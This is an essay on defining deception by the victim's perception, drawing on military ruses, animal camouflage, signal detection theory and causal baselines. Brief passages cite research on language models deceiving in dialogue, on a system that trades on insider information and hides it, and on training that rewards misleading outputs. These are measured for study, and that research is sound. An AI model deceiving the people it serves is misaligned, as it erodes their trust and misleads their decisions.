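# Defining deception between agents by what the victim perceives

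## Deception, perception and the cases a definition must handle

In its simplest form, the perceptual definition of deception is that one agent deceives another when it makes the other recognise something that is not there, or stops it from recognising something that is there. An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it, such as a person, a bird, a robot or an email filter. The definition has no standard statement, but parts of it appear in work on military ruses, animal mimicry, the philosophy of lying and, more recently, computer science, where people who build machines have needed a notion of deception that a machine can take part in.

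### The basic terms

Take a parked car. The driver has left a laptop on the back seat with a coat thrown over it, and has stuck to the dashboard a small red light that blinks like an alarm's but has no alarm behind it. A thief looks in through the window, sees a coat and a blinking light, and walks on. The driver is the deceiver, the agent whose act or trait misleads. The thief is the victim, the agent that the deceiver misleads. (The word carries no sympathy. It only marks the position.)

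The state of the car reaches the thief through a sensory channel, in this case light that passes through the glass and into his eyes. An agent's sensory channel is the whole path by which the state of the world reaches it as input, through its sensors and any messages it receives, so a phone call from a lookout would also be part of the thief's channel. The thief sorts this input into categories. A category is a class of things or situations that the victim tells apart from others and responds to differently. For example, the thief breaks into a car with something worth stealing and leaves a car with an alarm alone. The victim doesn't need to have names for its categories, so a frog that snaps at small moving things and flees from large ones has at least two.

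The recogniser is the process that takes sensory input and reports whether a category is present. In the thief, it is visual processing plus a little thought. In a spam filter, it is a calculation that produces a score. The driver uses the red light to make the thief's recogniser report an alarm where there is none, and the coat to keep it from reporting a laptop that is there.

### The usual definition, and where it stops fitting

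Philosophers have mostly defined deception in terms of belief. On the traditional definition, as James Edwin Mahon states it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A variant from the philosopher Thomas Carson requires only that the deceiver not believe it to be true. Social scientists largely define deception in terms of belief too. Chadwick and Stanyer (2021) found that most accounts of the last thirty years, across several disciplines, treat deception as intentional and aimed at false belief.

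The word "intentionally" excludes honest mistakes and objects that merely look misleading. Mahon points out that under a dictionary definition of deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false, a white object that looks red under a certain light would be a deceiver.

The traditional definition works well for the blinking light. The driver meant the thief to believe there was an alarm, knew there was none, and succeeded. The coat is a slightly harder case, because the thief may have no belief about a laptop at all, and philosophers disagree about whether keeping someone ignorant counts as deceiving him.

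Definitions that require intention and belief are hardest to apply when the deceiver or victim has a simple mind, or none. A stick insect intends nothing and knows nothing about what birds believe. The bird may have beliefs (Mahon allows that dogs, chimpanzees and infants possibly do), but a biologist can describe how it comes to overlook the insect without first settling that question. In *Evaluating Deception Theories for Applicability to Cyber Operations*, Grant and Henderson (2025) note that the deceiver, the victim or both may be "virtual entities", as when malware exploits a flaw in an application to get into a computer, or when bots spread disinformation to human readers. They call it a philosophical issue whether such entities have cognitive faculties, and don't try to resolve it. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*,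 say more bluntly that computer science had to widen the definition to include machines that are incapable of belief.

"The filter believes the message is genuine" is often harmless shorthand, but anyone who uses it still has to explain what it stands for. In a spam filter or a radar set, that will be some input, a category and a report, and once these are described, the word "belief" adds nothing.

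For engineers, Mahon's definition can also be too coarse to design with. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017) make this complaint in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, a review of 24 articles on deception as a defence for computer networks and private data. They start from a broad version of the definition, which also counts preventing a true belief. Under that version, setting up a decoy server and issuing random search queries to confuse a tracking company both count as interfering with beliefs, but the definition doesn't explain how to do either. For a finer division, Pawlick and colleagues build on a distinction from Barton Whaley's work between hiding the real and showing the false.

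### Deception as distorted perception

*Cheating and Deception* (Bell and Whaley, 1982) defines deception as "the advantageous distortion of perceived reality" and bases a general theory on that definition. Whaley, a scholar of military deception, and J. Bowyer Bell, who wrote about revolts and insurgencies, met in 1979 to work out what kinds of deception there are. According to Bell, only magicians had examined deception in general, while historians had only collected cases.

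That phrase mentions neither belief nor intention, and it was clearly meant to cover more than people. It requires only that the victim misperceives and the deceiver gains. The chameleon does not think about shifting its colours, but the same work counts it as a deceiver, under the same headings as a general. Liu and colleagues quote the definition without the word "advantageous", and that shorter version would again count a trick of the light that benefits nobody as deception. Whaley himself did not always leave intention out. His classification from the same year, summarised in the National Research Council's *A Broader Concept of Deception* (1991), reserves "deception proper" for deliberate misrepresentation and puts unintentional misleading in a separate class.

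One of Bell and Whaley's examples shows how the distortion comes about. A general orders a captain to take his men to the left and stir up some dust, and an hour later a major attacks on the right. The captain reproduces only one of a marching army's many characteristics, the dust, and projects it through a channel, the air between the two sides. If the enemy commander takes the dust for an army, the ruse has become what Bell and Whaley call an illusion. The general can plan the dust but can only anticipate the illusion, because the enemy has to accept it. A ruse often needs to reproduce only a few characteristics, as when a hat on a stick draws enemy fire.

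They also sort ruses by whether they make the victim overlook something or see it as benign, desirable, unappealing or dangerous. A submarine in a noisy ocean goes unnoticed, the Trojan horse looks desirable, and a moth with large false eyes on its wings looks dangerous. In each case the deceiver benefits from the victim's usual response to things of that kind.

### Two routes and six tactics

On this account, a deceiver can distort what someone perceives in only two ways, by hiding the real (dissimulation) or by showing the false (simulation). Showing something false always hides something as well (a rubber tank has to conceal that it is rubber), but Bell and Whaley say that hiding almost never involves showing. They divide each way into three tactics and describe these as operations on a pattern, the set of characteristics by which the victim would recognize the thing.

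| Route | Tactic | What happens to the pattern | Example from nature | Example from human affairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the real | Masking | It disappears or blends into the background | A polar bear on snow | A battleship painted sea-grey |
| Hiding the real | Repackaging | It changes to match some other thing's | An insect that looks like a stick | A warship disguised as a small freighter |
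| Hiding the real | Dazzling | It blurs, so that the victim is less certain of it | An octopus releasing ink | A military code |
| Showing the false | Mimicking | A copy of an existing pattern appears | An egg that matches those of the host bird | A hunter's duck call |
| Showing the false | Inventing | A new pattern appears | An anglerfish with a lure like a tiny fish | A fake airfield |
| Showing the false | Decoying | An extra, alternative pattern appears and draws the victim to it | A bird that flutters as if crippled, away from its nest | A quarterback who looks left and runs right |

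The tactics for hiding something differ in how much the victim already knows. Masking is for a victim who has noticed nothing. Repackaging makes him mistake what he notices for something else. Dazzling is the remaining option when he knows the thing is there. In 1944, for example, General Patton's planners could not hide his Third Army's move to relieve Bastogne, because the volume of radio traffic would have revealed it, so they sent movement orders to five "Third Armies", only one of which was real.

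Decoying, like dazzling, is used on a victim who expects something, but it raises his certainty about an alternative instead of lowering his certainty about the real thing. Daniel and Herbig, who also study military deception, make much the same distinction. Their scheme, which the National Research Council also describes, separates deceptions that increase ambiguity and leave the target confused from those that reduce ambiguity by building up one wrong alternative.

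Mimicking differs from inventing in that there is an original to copy. At Liège in August 1914, the Germans assembled about 20,000 men from units of five different corps, each wearing its own identifying patches, so the force looked like about 150,000, and the Belgians withdrew their infantry screen. This was mimicking because the five corps existed. British planners in the Second World War were inventing when they let a dead body wash up in Spain as an officer carrying misleading papers, because the officer had never existed.

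The categories are less distinct than the table suggests. Bell and Whaley classify the stick-like insect as repackaging and the praying mantis, which also looks like a stick, as mimicking. The two differ in the benefit, since the insect avoids being eaten and the mantis gets its prey to come close. So you could not always identify the tactic from a complete description of what reaches the victim's eyes. Bell and Whaley also classify aluminium foil thrown out to protect aircraft from radar as masking, though they say that it "confounds" the radar, which is their word for what dazzling does.

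Nor is it clear that two people applying the scheme would agree. By the National Research Council's account, Whaley held that every deception pairs one way of hiding with one way of showing, which gives nine combinations, and he managed to place every trick on an exhaustive list of magic tricks in one of the nine. Whether independent judges would have placed them in the same ones, nobody had checked. (The nine pairs also sit badly with the claim that hiding mostly goes on without showing.)

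None of this has much reduced the scheme's influence. Grant and Henderson report that it has shaped modern military doctrine and that writers on cyber deception use it extensively, though some question how well it applies to that field. The tactics give a designer a useful list of methods, but they don't settle what counts as deception.

### Six test cases

The cases below pull a definition in different directions. The suitcase goes back to Kant, whose packer was hoping to catch a thief.

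- An army inflates a dummy tank at the edge of a wood and leaves it for enemy aircraft to find. A pilot flies over, sees the outline of a tank and radios that one is there.
- A stick insect sits motionless on a twig of its own colour while a bird searches the branch for food. The bird looks straight at it and hops on.
- A female firefly of the genus *Photuris* answers a passing male of another genus, *Photinus*, with the flash that a female of his own species would give. He flies down to mate, and she eats him.
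- An aircraft approaches a radar station while a transmitter floods the radar's receiver with noise. The operator knows that someone is jamming the set, but he cannot tell from the screen where the aircraft is, or whether there is one.
- A man who means to stay at home packs a suitcase in full view of others, so that they will think he is leaving. He says nothing to anyone, and the suitcase is a real suitcase with real clothes in it.
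- A clerk who has forgotten to post a letter tells her employer that she posted it this morning. He hears every word correctly and believes her.

What goes wrong in the victim may differ from case to case. The victim might have a false belief, or its recogniser might produce a wrong output or fail to produce the right one. Perhaps the only thing that goes wrong is that the victim takes an action it would have done better to avoid.

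A definition must also tie the victim's error to something the deceiver did or to some trait it has, because victims can make the same errors without being deceived. Birds overlook insects for many reasons, such as bad light or a full stomach, and a pilot can mistake a barn for a tank without anyone causing the mistake.

The last question is why the deceiver misleads. The man with the suitcase plans to, while the stick insect does so without a plan because it descends from insects that birds overlooked. A program may mislead because its training rewarded misleading outputs. Anyone who defines deception without requiring intention has to say which of these explanations are enough to count as deception, and how they differ from luck.

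## Deception as false recognition or blocked recognition

The formal version of the definition below combines ideas from three sources, none of which uses its notation. The division between showing the false and hiding the real comes from Bell and Whaley. The recogniser that answers yes or no on noisy evidence comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists and biologists use to study how people and animals tell things apart under uncertainty. The comparison with what would otherwise have happened comes from the theory of causation.

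### The definition in symbols

Take the pilot who flies over the dummy tank. Let w stand for the state of the world, meaning everything relevant that the deceiver's act leaves alone, including whether there is a real tank at the edge of the wood. Let a stand for the act, here inflating the dummy. The sensory channel h turns the two into the victim's input x:

x = h(w, a)

The recogniser R takes this input and outputs 1 (yes) or 0 (no) for each of the victim's categories k, so R(tank, x) = 1 means that the pilot, given what he sees, reports a tank. The truth T(k, w) is 1 if something in category k is present and 0 otherwise. The baseline is what the victim would have recognised had the deceiver not acted. Not acting, which here means leaving the ground empty, is written a₀. The victim's input would then have been x₀ = h(w, a₀), and the baseline is R(k, x₀).

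A deceiver can then mislead the victim about what is present in these ways:

- False recognition of k, where T(k, w) = 0, R(k, x) = 1 and R(k, x₀) = 0. There is no tank, the pilot reports one, and he would have reported none over empty ground.
- Blocked recognition of k, where T(k, w) = 1, R(k, x) = 0 and R(k, x₀) = 1. There is a tank under a net, the pilot reports nothing, and he would have reported the tank if it had stood in the open.
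- Substitution of j for k, where one act does both: T(k, w) = 1 and T(j, w) = 0, but R(k, x) = 0 and R(j, x) = 1, while R(k, x₀) = 1 and R(j, x₀) = 0. The army dresses the tank up as a lorry, and the pilot reports a lorry.

The same w appears in x and in x₀, so the comparison holds the truth fixed. Suppose an army drives a tank up to the wood in thick fog without trying to hide it, and the pilot reports nothing. The comparison must keep the tank in place, and the army has done nothing to its appearance that we could remove. The fog alone explains the miss. The pilot would have been right if the tank had stayed away, but that comparison changes whether there is a tank.

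Substitution needs its own formula because two victims can overlook the same thing for different reasons. Biologists who study camouflage distinguish crypsis, in which the animal avoids detection, from masquerade, in which the predator detects the animal but takes it for something inedible. *Finding a signal hidden among noise* (Galloway, Green and colleagues, 2020), a review of how predators overcome camouflage, describes most forms of camouflage as weakening the signal relative to the background, and masquerade as adding a false signal. A bird that never separates a stick insect from the branch has its recognition of "insect" blocked, while one that sees the insect but takes it for a twig has substituted "twig" for "insect".

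The two can be hard to tell apart by watching the bird, since it moves on in both cases. Galloway and colleagues mention the same difficulty with cuttlefish that make themselves look like rocks, where it is hard to show that a predator has mistaken the cuttlefish for a rock rather than failed to notice it against a rocky background.

A category can also concern where something is. Rubin and Kawahara (2023), in *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions*, sort deceptive traits by whether they mislead about what an object is or where it is. A butterfly with a false head at its tail end draws the predator's attack to the wrong place because the predator falsely recognizes something like "head at this end".

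### Error, cause and explanation

The formulas combine two conditions. The error clause requires the victim's answer to be wrong, R(k, x) ≠ T(k, w). The cause clause requires that the answer would have been right at baseline, R(k, x₀) = T(k, w). A full definition also needs an explanation clause, which gives the reason the misleading act or trait occurs.

Without the error clause, any influence on the victim would count as deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares a score for influence with a score for error. Language models play out conversations, such as a seller persuading a buyer to view a house, and a model estimates what the listener believes at each point. The first score, deceptive regret, adds up how far the listener's beliefs move. The second, belief misalignment, is the distance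 between the listener's beliefs and the truth after the conversation, minus the distance before it. A seller who corrects a buyer's mistake would score high on deceptive regret and below zero on belief misalignment.

Belief misalignment also correlated slightly better with human judgements of deceptiveness (0.79 against 0.74). Those figures come from 20 people rating 60 conversations, so I wouldn't rely on the gap, and the case of the honest seller is the better argument.

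The baseline has to be the state the victim would have been in without the deceiver's action. Belief misalignment instead uses the victim's state beforehand, which works when the deceiver introduces an error but fails when the deceiver preserves one. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) describes definitions, based on work by the philosophers Chisholm and Feehan, under which causing someone to continue believing something can be deception, as well as causing him to start. Suppose the pilot correctly reported a tank yesterday. Overnight the army replaces the tank with a dummy, and today he reports a tank again. His report hasn't changed, but without the dummy he would have reported empty ground.

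Whether a victim ends up wrong can also depend on the category. In an example from Pruss (2023), Alice believes Bob is to blame for some terrible act. You know that Bob never did it, but you have no hope of persuading her. So you show her that her evidence supports at most that he did it without being to blame, and hope she'll settle on that, although it is also false. It seems odd to call this deceiving Alice. Yet she now wrongly reports the category "Bob did it innocently", which she wouldn't have reported if you had kept quiet. On "Bob is to blame", she has gone from wrong to right. If we added up the errors over all categories, you wouldn't count as deceiving her, but neither would a liar who told one useful truth with each lie. The definition above applies to each category separately, so it doesn't settle whether you deceived Alice overall.

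Suppose that a farmer abandons a harvester at the edge of the wood, and its unloading pipe happens to stick out like a gun. The pilot reports a tank. There is no tank, and he would not have reported one without the harvester, so the error and cause clauses both hold. But nobody has deceived him. The harvester may produce exactly the same input as the dummy, so whether the pilot is deceived depends on why the object is there.

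Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, makes the same point with a machine that tosses two coins. One coin determines whether the machine says it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it trades and keeps quiet. This looks like a cover-up, but nothing in the machine picks the false report because of its effect on anyone. Weighting the coins would make the combination more common without making it more deceptive.

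Shkolnikov then defines deceit by the system's intent to mislead and to achieve an objective. Such intent is one way to fill in the explanation clause, and an evolved function is another. The clause can stay open for now, as long as it excludes the harvester and the coins.

### Mechner's four categories

The published definition closest to this one is in *Anatomy of deception* (2010), where the behavioural psychologist Mechner uses a symbolic language to describe acts and their consequences. In the form of deception he concentrates on, one party's act causes another to misperceive, fail to perceive, mispredict or fail to predict some consequence. The mistake can also concern what Mechner calls the consequence's modifiers, which include its size, probability, delay and whether it is good or bad for someone. For example, a person who eats a poisoned cake may be right that it is a cake and wrong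 only about whether it will do him good.

Misperceiving corresponds roughly to false recognition or substitution, and failing to perceive to blocked recognition. Mechner states the error clause explicitly and the cause clause more or less explicitly. In his formula for disguises, the victim normally perceives the situation but doesn't if the deceiver acts. His examples are prey that uses camouflage and an employee who looks busy when the boss is watching.

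The prediction categories add cases in which the victim sees everything correctly but mispredicts, or fails to predict, what will happen. The neighbours of the man who packs a suitcase recognise the suitcase, the clothes and the packing, but wrongly predict that he will leave. Similarly, the victim of a booby trap correctly sees a door handle but mispredicts what will happen when he turns it. Mechner also uses the distinction between misprediction and failure to predict to separate two versions of the Normandy landings. The Germans mispredicted the invasion because they expected it at the wrong place. If they had expected no invasion, they would have failed to predict it.

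To fit this into the notation, let k be a future event, such as "he leaves tonight", and let T(k, w) indicate whether it happens. The truth may then not yet be settled when the victim answers. If the man with the suitcase changes his mind and leaves after all, his neighbours turn out to have been right, and the error clause no longer holds, although he set out to fool them. You can avoid this by choosing a category about the present ("he means to leave"), but then the recogniser has to identify someone else's plans, which requires much more than sight.

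Failure to predict is also a very broad criterion. Mechner accepts that any surprise is a deception "in the limited sense" of being an unpredicted event. The baseline narrows this considerably. A surprise party involves blocked recognition only if the guest would have predicted it without some action by the hosts, such as parking their cars round the corner.

Mechner differs most over explanation. He treats intention as optional. A party intends a deception if it predicts the other's mistake, but it can deceive without predicting it. In his example, a suspect reaches into his pocket for identification, and a policeman misperceives what he is taking out and shoots him. Mechner says the suspect's act deceived the policeman. At one point he also counts a desert mirage as deception, though it has no deceiver. The error and cause clauses would count both the suspect and the harvester as deceivers,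 which I think is too broad. The policeman made a terrible mistake, but calling him deceived gives the wrong impression of the suspect.

### The dummy tank with noisy evidence

The recogniser described so far always gives the same answer to the same scene. Real pilots look through haze and at speed, and they sometimes make mistakes even when nobody is deceiving them. Signal detection theory allows for this by treating the victim's evidence as a number that varies from one look to the next. *Invisible Stimuli, Implicit Thresholds* explains that, in this theory, the observer has more or less evidence and a criterion that turns it into a yes or a no, rather than separate "detected" and "undetected" states.

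Suppose, for illustration, that the pilot's evidence for a tank follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and that its mean is 0 over empty ground and 2 over a tank in the open. He reports a tank whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold of 1. The threshold is one standard deviation above the mean for empty ground, so he gives a false alarm on 16% of passes over empty ground. It is also one standard deviation below the mean for a tank in the open, so he reports such a tank 84% of the time.

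A decoy raises the mean where there is no tank, say to 1.5, and camouflage lowers it where there is one, say to 0.5. The table gives the share of passes on which the pilot reports a tank, first with his original threshold and then with a stricter one.

| What is at the edge of the wood | Mean evidence | Reports a tank, threshold 1 | Reports a tank, threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 16% | 2% |
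| A tank in the open | 2 | 84% | 50% |
| A decoy | 1.5 | 69% | 31% |
| A camouflaged tank | 0.5 | 31% | 7% |

A pilot who has heard about decoys might reasonably raise his threshold to 2. This cuts his errors over decoys from 69% to 31%. It also means that he misses half of the tanks in the open and nearly all of the camouflaged ones. An enemy with both decoys and nets gains something whichever way he moves. (Jamming doesn't fit this picture as neatly, because it floods the channel with noise.)

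The best threshold depends on how common tanks are and how bad each mistake is. Sherratt and O'Neill (2023), in *Signal detection models as contextual bandits*, show that in this kind of model the log odds that something belongs to a category change linearly with the evidence. With the pilot's numbers, evidence of exactly 1 is equally likely with and without a tank, and evidence of exactly 2 is about 7.4 times as likely with one. So if both mistakes are equally bad, a threshold of 1 is best when tanks and empty ground are equally common, and a threshold of 2 makes sense when empty ground is about seven times as common as tanks.

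Victims don't start out knowing any of this. Sherratt and O'Neill had 36 volunteers accept or reject grey circles for points, where the shade gave an imperfect clue to which circles were worth accepting. A model in which the volunteers used the best threshold from the start predicted their choices badly. They learned as they went, and their choices best fitted a rule in which the chance of accepting rises smoothly with the expected payoff. A new pilot's decisions would probably also be less tidy than the table.

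Noise also makes the cause clause a matter of probability. If the pilot reports a tank on one pass over the decoy, he might have reported one over empty ground too. The quantity we need is the probability of necessity, which *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) defines as the probability that an effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. Courts ask a similar question when they decide whether a chemical caused someone's disease.

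Over 100 passes with the decoy, the pilot reports a tank about 69 times, compared with 16 times over empty ground. Suppose the decoy only ever adds evidence, so that he reports a tank on every pass where he would have reported one over empty ground. Then about 16 of the 69 reports would have happened without the decoy and the other 53 would not, so the probability of necessity is 53 out of 69, or 77%. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) calls this sort of assumption monotonicity and warns that the calculation relies on it critically. If a bad decoy could sometimes stop the pilot from reporting a tank that he would have imagined over empty ground, 77% would be the lowest possible value.

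The same calculation works for camouflage, with misses in place of false alarms, and again gives 77% at a threshold of 1. At a threshold of 2, the decoy is necessary for 93% of the false alarms it produces, but camouflage is necessary for only 46% of the misses. The stricter pilot rarely reports a tank when the ground is empty, but he would have overlooked half of the camouflaged tanks even in the open.

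The dummy tank in the original example still counts as deception by false recognition under this definition. The pilot reports a tank that is not there, he probably wouldn't have reported one over empty ground, and the army put the dummy there so that he would. Applying the definition doesn't require deciding what the pilot believes.

### Wrong answers and bad decisions

Someone who cares about consequences might object that a wrong report is harmless until the victim acts on it, so we should judge the victim's decision directly. One informal proposal circulated online does this with an imaginary judge. In its example, a police officer interrogates a murder suspect and must convict him or let him go. The judge shares the officer's aims, knows whether the suspect is guilty, and knows how each observation will sway the officer. An observation, or a set of them, is deceptive if the judge would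 rather the officer decided without it.

This definition needs no list of categories or theory of the suspect's motives, and it can deal with observations that are harmless singly but misleading together. But it gives strange results when an innocent suspect talks. If he truthfully admits he was the last person seen with the victim and is convicted because of it, the definition counts the admission as deceptive, because the judge would have wanted it removed. If he instead invents an alibi and the officer believes it and lets him go, the definition doesn't count the alibi as deceptive, because the decision is correct.

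The error clause works better for the alibi. The officer's report that the suspect was at home that evening is false, and he would not have made it without the story. The report is therefore an error even though the verdict was right. For the same reason, the pilot's report is an error even if his commander had already decided to stay away from the wood.

The error clause handles the admission better only if you choose the category carefully. The officer's answer is true for "last person seen with the victim" but false for "murderer", and the officer would have been right about "murderer" had the suspect stayed silent. The error and cause clauses therefore both hold for "murderer", and the honest suspect looks like a deceiver. The explanation clause clears him because he made the admission as an honest answer, and its misleading effect played no part in why he made it. Any definition that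 looks only at the effect on the victim will have trouble with honest statements that mislead.

The LessWrong post *a criteron for deception* proposes a test that takes the speaker into account without mentioning intention. Alice deceives Bob if she expects her statement to make him more surprised to learn the truth as she understands it. The post measures surprise as −ln p, where p is the probability Bob gives to what turns out to be true. If the pilot puts the chance of a tank at 10% before he sees the dummy and at 80% afterwards, his surprise at learning there is none rises from 0.11 to 1.61.

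This correctly avoids counting people as deceivers when they pass on a falsehood they believe. It also counts a dummy that fools nobody as deception, so long as the army expected it to work, whereas under the error clause it would be a failed attempt. But it requires the deceiver to have expectations, and the stick insect presumably has none. It also doesn't fully resolve the case of the admission. The suspect may expect the officer to become better informed about who was seen with the victim and worse informed about who the killer was, so whether he counts as deceiving the officer depends on which effect he expects to be larger.

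### What to compare a permanent trait with

The natural baseline for an act is that the deceiver doesn't perform it. Even this can be ambiguous, and Bell and Whaley's claim that a rubber tank also hides something depends on which baseline we choose. If a₀ is empty ground, the baseline contains no rubber for the pilot to recognise, so the dummy produces only false recognition. If a₀ is the same rubber lying in an obvious heap, the dummy also hides the rubber, as Bell and Whaley claim.

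The clerk who falsely says that she has posted a letter raises a more serious problem. If she had said nothing, her employer might have assumed that the letter had gone. He would then have been wrong anyway, so the cause clause fails if we compare her lie with silence. It holds if we compare the lie with an honest answer, since he would then have been right. An honest answer seems the better baseline if he asked her directly, but it wouldn't work as a general rule, because everyone who fails to tell you something would then count as keeping you from recognising it.

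A deceiver with a permanent trait never has a moment when it could have done otherwise. The stick insect has always looked like a twig. Without that trait it would have to look like something else, so it is unclear what the bird would have recognised instead.

Philosophers and computer scientists who define harm have faced the same question of which baseline to use, since a treatment harms a patient only if he is worse off than under some alternative. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) makes the default action an input that the user must supply, and notes that the definition doesn't determine which default to choose. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) includes a default in the causal model itself, as a number between 0 and 1 on the same scale as the value of the outcomes. Both approaches require you to state the baseline, though neither determines the right one. For the insect, the claim might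 become that its shape deceives the bird relative to a plain insect of the same size and colour.

The study *Functional and evolutionary synergy of trait components can explain the existence of leaf masquerade in katydids* pinned artificial wings, baited with a mealworm, to bark where wild birds could find them. The wings were leaf green, bark brown or an unnatural blue, and were shaped like an oval leaf, a long leaf or a rectangle. Colour and shape both improved survival, and their combined effect was not simply the sum of their separate effects. Using several controls let the researchers check that the birds were mistaking the wings for leaves, rather than overlooking them against the bark or avoiding them as unfamiliar.

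Each control is a different a₀, and none is an ordinary katydid. A blue rectangle has no leaf-like features, but its strangeness may also put birds off. A brown leaf shape lacks only the colour, but it blends into the bark. The size of the effect, and possibly its existence, depends on which control is used.

If the baseline animal can be chosen freely, almost any animal counts as a deceiver. A brown sparrow is harder to spot than a bright orange one, but few people would say that it deceives hawks by not being orange. Requiring the baseline animal to differ only in the feature under discussion helps, but the explanation clause helps more. If stick insects look like twigs because birds overlooked their more twig-like ancestors, then the right baseline is a stick insect without that resemblance, and its less twig-like relatives are a reasonable guide to what it would look like.

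Researchers can also test for masquerade by changing the victim's experience instead of the animal's appearance. Rubin and Kawahara describe an experiment in which chicks met twig-like caterpillars on a blank background, where the caterpillars couldn't blend in. Chicks that were already familiar with twigs approached more slowly and handled the caterpillars more cautiously than chicks that weren't. In a similar experiment, ghost mantises, which look like dead leaves, caught more crickets if the crickets had previously met real dead leaves and found them harmless.

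In the notation, this keeps the input x and replaces the recogniser R with one that has never learned the category "twig". If the insect then fares worse, its protection came at least partly from being mistaken for a twig. The method works only when the victim has to learn the category. It doesn't apply to an insect that the bird never notices, because the bird hasn't mistaken that insect for anything.

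## Where in the sensory channel the deceiver acts

The definition uses a single function, h, to represent everything that happens between the tank and the pilot's input. The formulas are the same wherever along that path the army interferes, but where it interferes determines what it has to build and how the pilot could detect the deception.

The army can change the object itself, by inflating a dummy tank or throwing a net over a real one. It can change the medium between the object and the sensor, by laying smoke across the wood. If the pilot relies on a camera, it might break into the camera's software and alter the reading. It can also draw the pilot's attention to the far end of the valley while the tanks move, without altering the image. Or it can interfere with his processing of the image, perhaps by planting a recognition manual that misidentifies its newest tank.

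A pilot who flies lower may see that a dummy tank is rubber. Flying lower doesn't help if the deceiver has altered his camera, because it will show him a closer view of the same false tank, so he would do better to look out of the window.

The formulas don't capture the manual's effect. They compare R(k, x) with R(k, x₀), using the same recogniser both times. The manual changes nothing that reaches the pilot's eyes as he flies over the wood, so x and x₀ are identical and the formulas give no difference. To cover this case, the recogniser must also depend on the act, so that the comparison is between R(k, x, a) and R(k, x₀, a₀).

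### Kopp's four categories

Kopp, Korb and Mills (2018), in *Information-theoretic models of deception*, classify deceptions by what they do to the victim's information. Borden, who worked on electronic warfare, and Kopp, who was trying to explain deceptions in social life and computing, arrived at the scheme independently in 1999. It starts from Claude Shannon's formula for the most information that a noisy channel can carry:

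C = W log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, W is the bandwidth (the range of frequencies available), S is the signal power and N is the noise power. With a bandwidth of 1 hertz and a signal 15 times as strong as the noise, the channel can carry 4 bits per second. If the noise grows to 100 times the signal, the capacity falls to about 0.014 bits per second.

Degradation makes the signal S small compared with the noise N. Camouflage does this by weakening the signal until it blends into the background, which Kopp and colleagues call the covert form. Jamming adds noise until it hides the signal, and this form is overt because the victim can tell something is wrong. Denial reduces the bandwidth W by disabling the victim's means of collecting information. Kopp and colleagues give the example of a card player who sits in front of a bright window so that his opponent can't read his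 face.

Corruption replaces a real message with a false one that the victim cannot distinguish from the real one. An aircraft does this when it sends a radar false echoes that show the aircraft in the wrong position. Subversion changes how the victim processes messages, as when political "spin" persuades voters to see an awkward fact more favourably.

| Category | What changes | Example | Usual recognition error |
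|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation, covert | The signal sinks into the background | A camouflaged insect | Blocked recognition |
| Degradation, overt | Noise drowns the signal | A jammed radar | None, if the victim knows it cannot tell |
| Corruption | A false message passes for a real one | False radar echoes | False recognition or substitution |
| Denial | The receiver stops working | A laser that disables a sensor | None, if the victim knows it cannot tell |
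| Subversion | The victim's processing changes | Political spin | Either kind, or none |

The last column is an attempt to match the scheme to the perceptual definition, and some of the matches are good. For example, *Cutting Through the Tangled Web* (Brumley, Kopp and Korb, 2012) distinguishes covert degradation from corruption by whether the victim fails to perceive the attacker or misidentifies it. Biologists distinguish crypsis from masquerade in the same way.

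Brumley and colleagues' test for separating corruption from subversion is harder to use. In corruption, the victim responds voluntarily to a false picture of the world, while in subversion the false message triggers an involuntary response that harms the victim. When a male *Photinus* firefly flies down to a predator's false flash, it isn't clear what would make his descent voluntary, and they admit that biological cases are often difficult to separate. Under the perceptual definition, this question doesn't need an answer, because he recognises a mate that isn't there whether or not he could have stayed away.

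Subversion also includes acts that cause no recognition error. A virus that makes a computer wipe its own disk may cause no such error, and calling this sabotage deception adds little. A signal that makes a missile's fuse go off early does cause one, because the fuse "recognises" a target that isn't there.

Kopp has argued that the four categories are exhaustive because there is one for each term of Shannon's formula and one for the victim's underlying probabilities. The formula only partly supports this, since only degradation and denial reduce the channel's capacity. Capacity measures how much information can get through, not whether it is true, so a corrupted message can leave W, S and N unchanged. For example, the clerk who lies to her employer about posting the letter does not reduce the capacity of the channel between them.

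For corruption, Kopp and colleagues therefore turn to measures of similarity. One of these compares how compactly you can describe two messages separately and together:

D(X, Y) = (K(XY) − min(K(X), K(Y))) / max(K(X), K(Y))

Here K is the length of the shortest description, which a compression program such as ZIP can estimate, and the similarity is 1 − D. If two pictures compress to 100 kilobytes each and to 110 together, D is 0.1 and the similarity is 0.9. A hat on a stick probably isn't very similar to a soldier by such a measure, yet it draws fire. The deception depends on how similar the victim judges the two to be, and Kopp and colleagues accept that finding this out for a given victim is an empirical problem.

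### Altering what a robot's sensors report

*Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen, 2025) studies a deceiver that alters sensor readings. In its opening example, a robot uses the colours of beacons to find its way to a protected area, and the defenders swap some of the colours so that it goes to a guard tower instead. The mathematics would be the same if the defenders changed the colour readings inside the robot instead of the beacons.

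In one model of deception, the robot's surroundings are a partially observable Markov decision process. Each action leads to a new state with a known probability, and the robot receives only an observation, which several states may share. The robot follows a finite-state controller, a fixed table that gives the next action based on the current observation and a small memory. Before the robot sets out, the deceiver can arrange for it to receive one observation whenever it should receive another. Each alteration has a cost, and the total must stay within a budget. The deceiver tries to maximize the probability that the robot reaches a chosen decoy.

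Checking a given set of alterations is straightforward. You combine the state of the world and the robot's memory into one state, and calculate the probability of moving between each pair of combined states. The probability of reaching the decoy from any state is the average of the probabilities of reaching it from each possible next state, weighted by how likely that next state is. Writing this out for every state gives a set of equations to solve.

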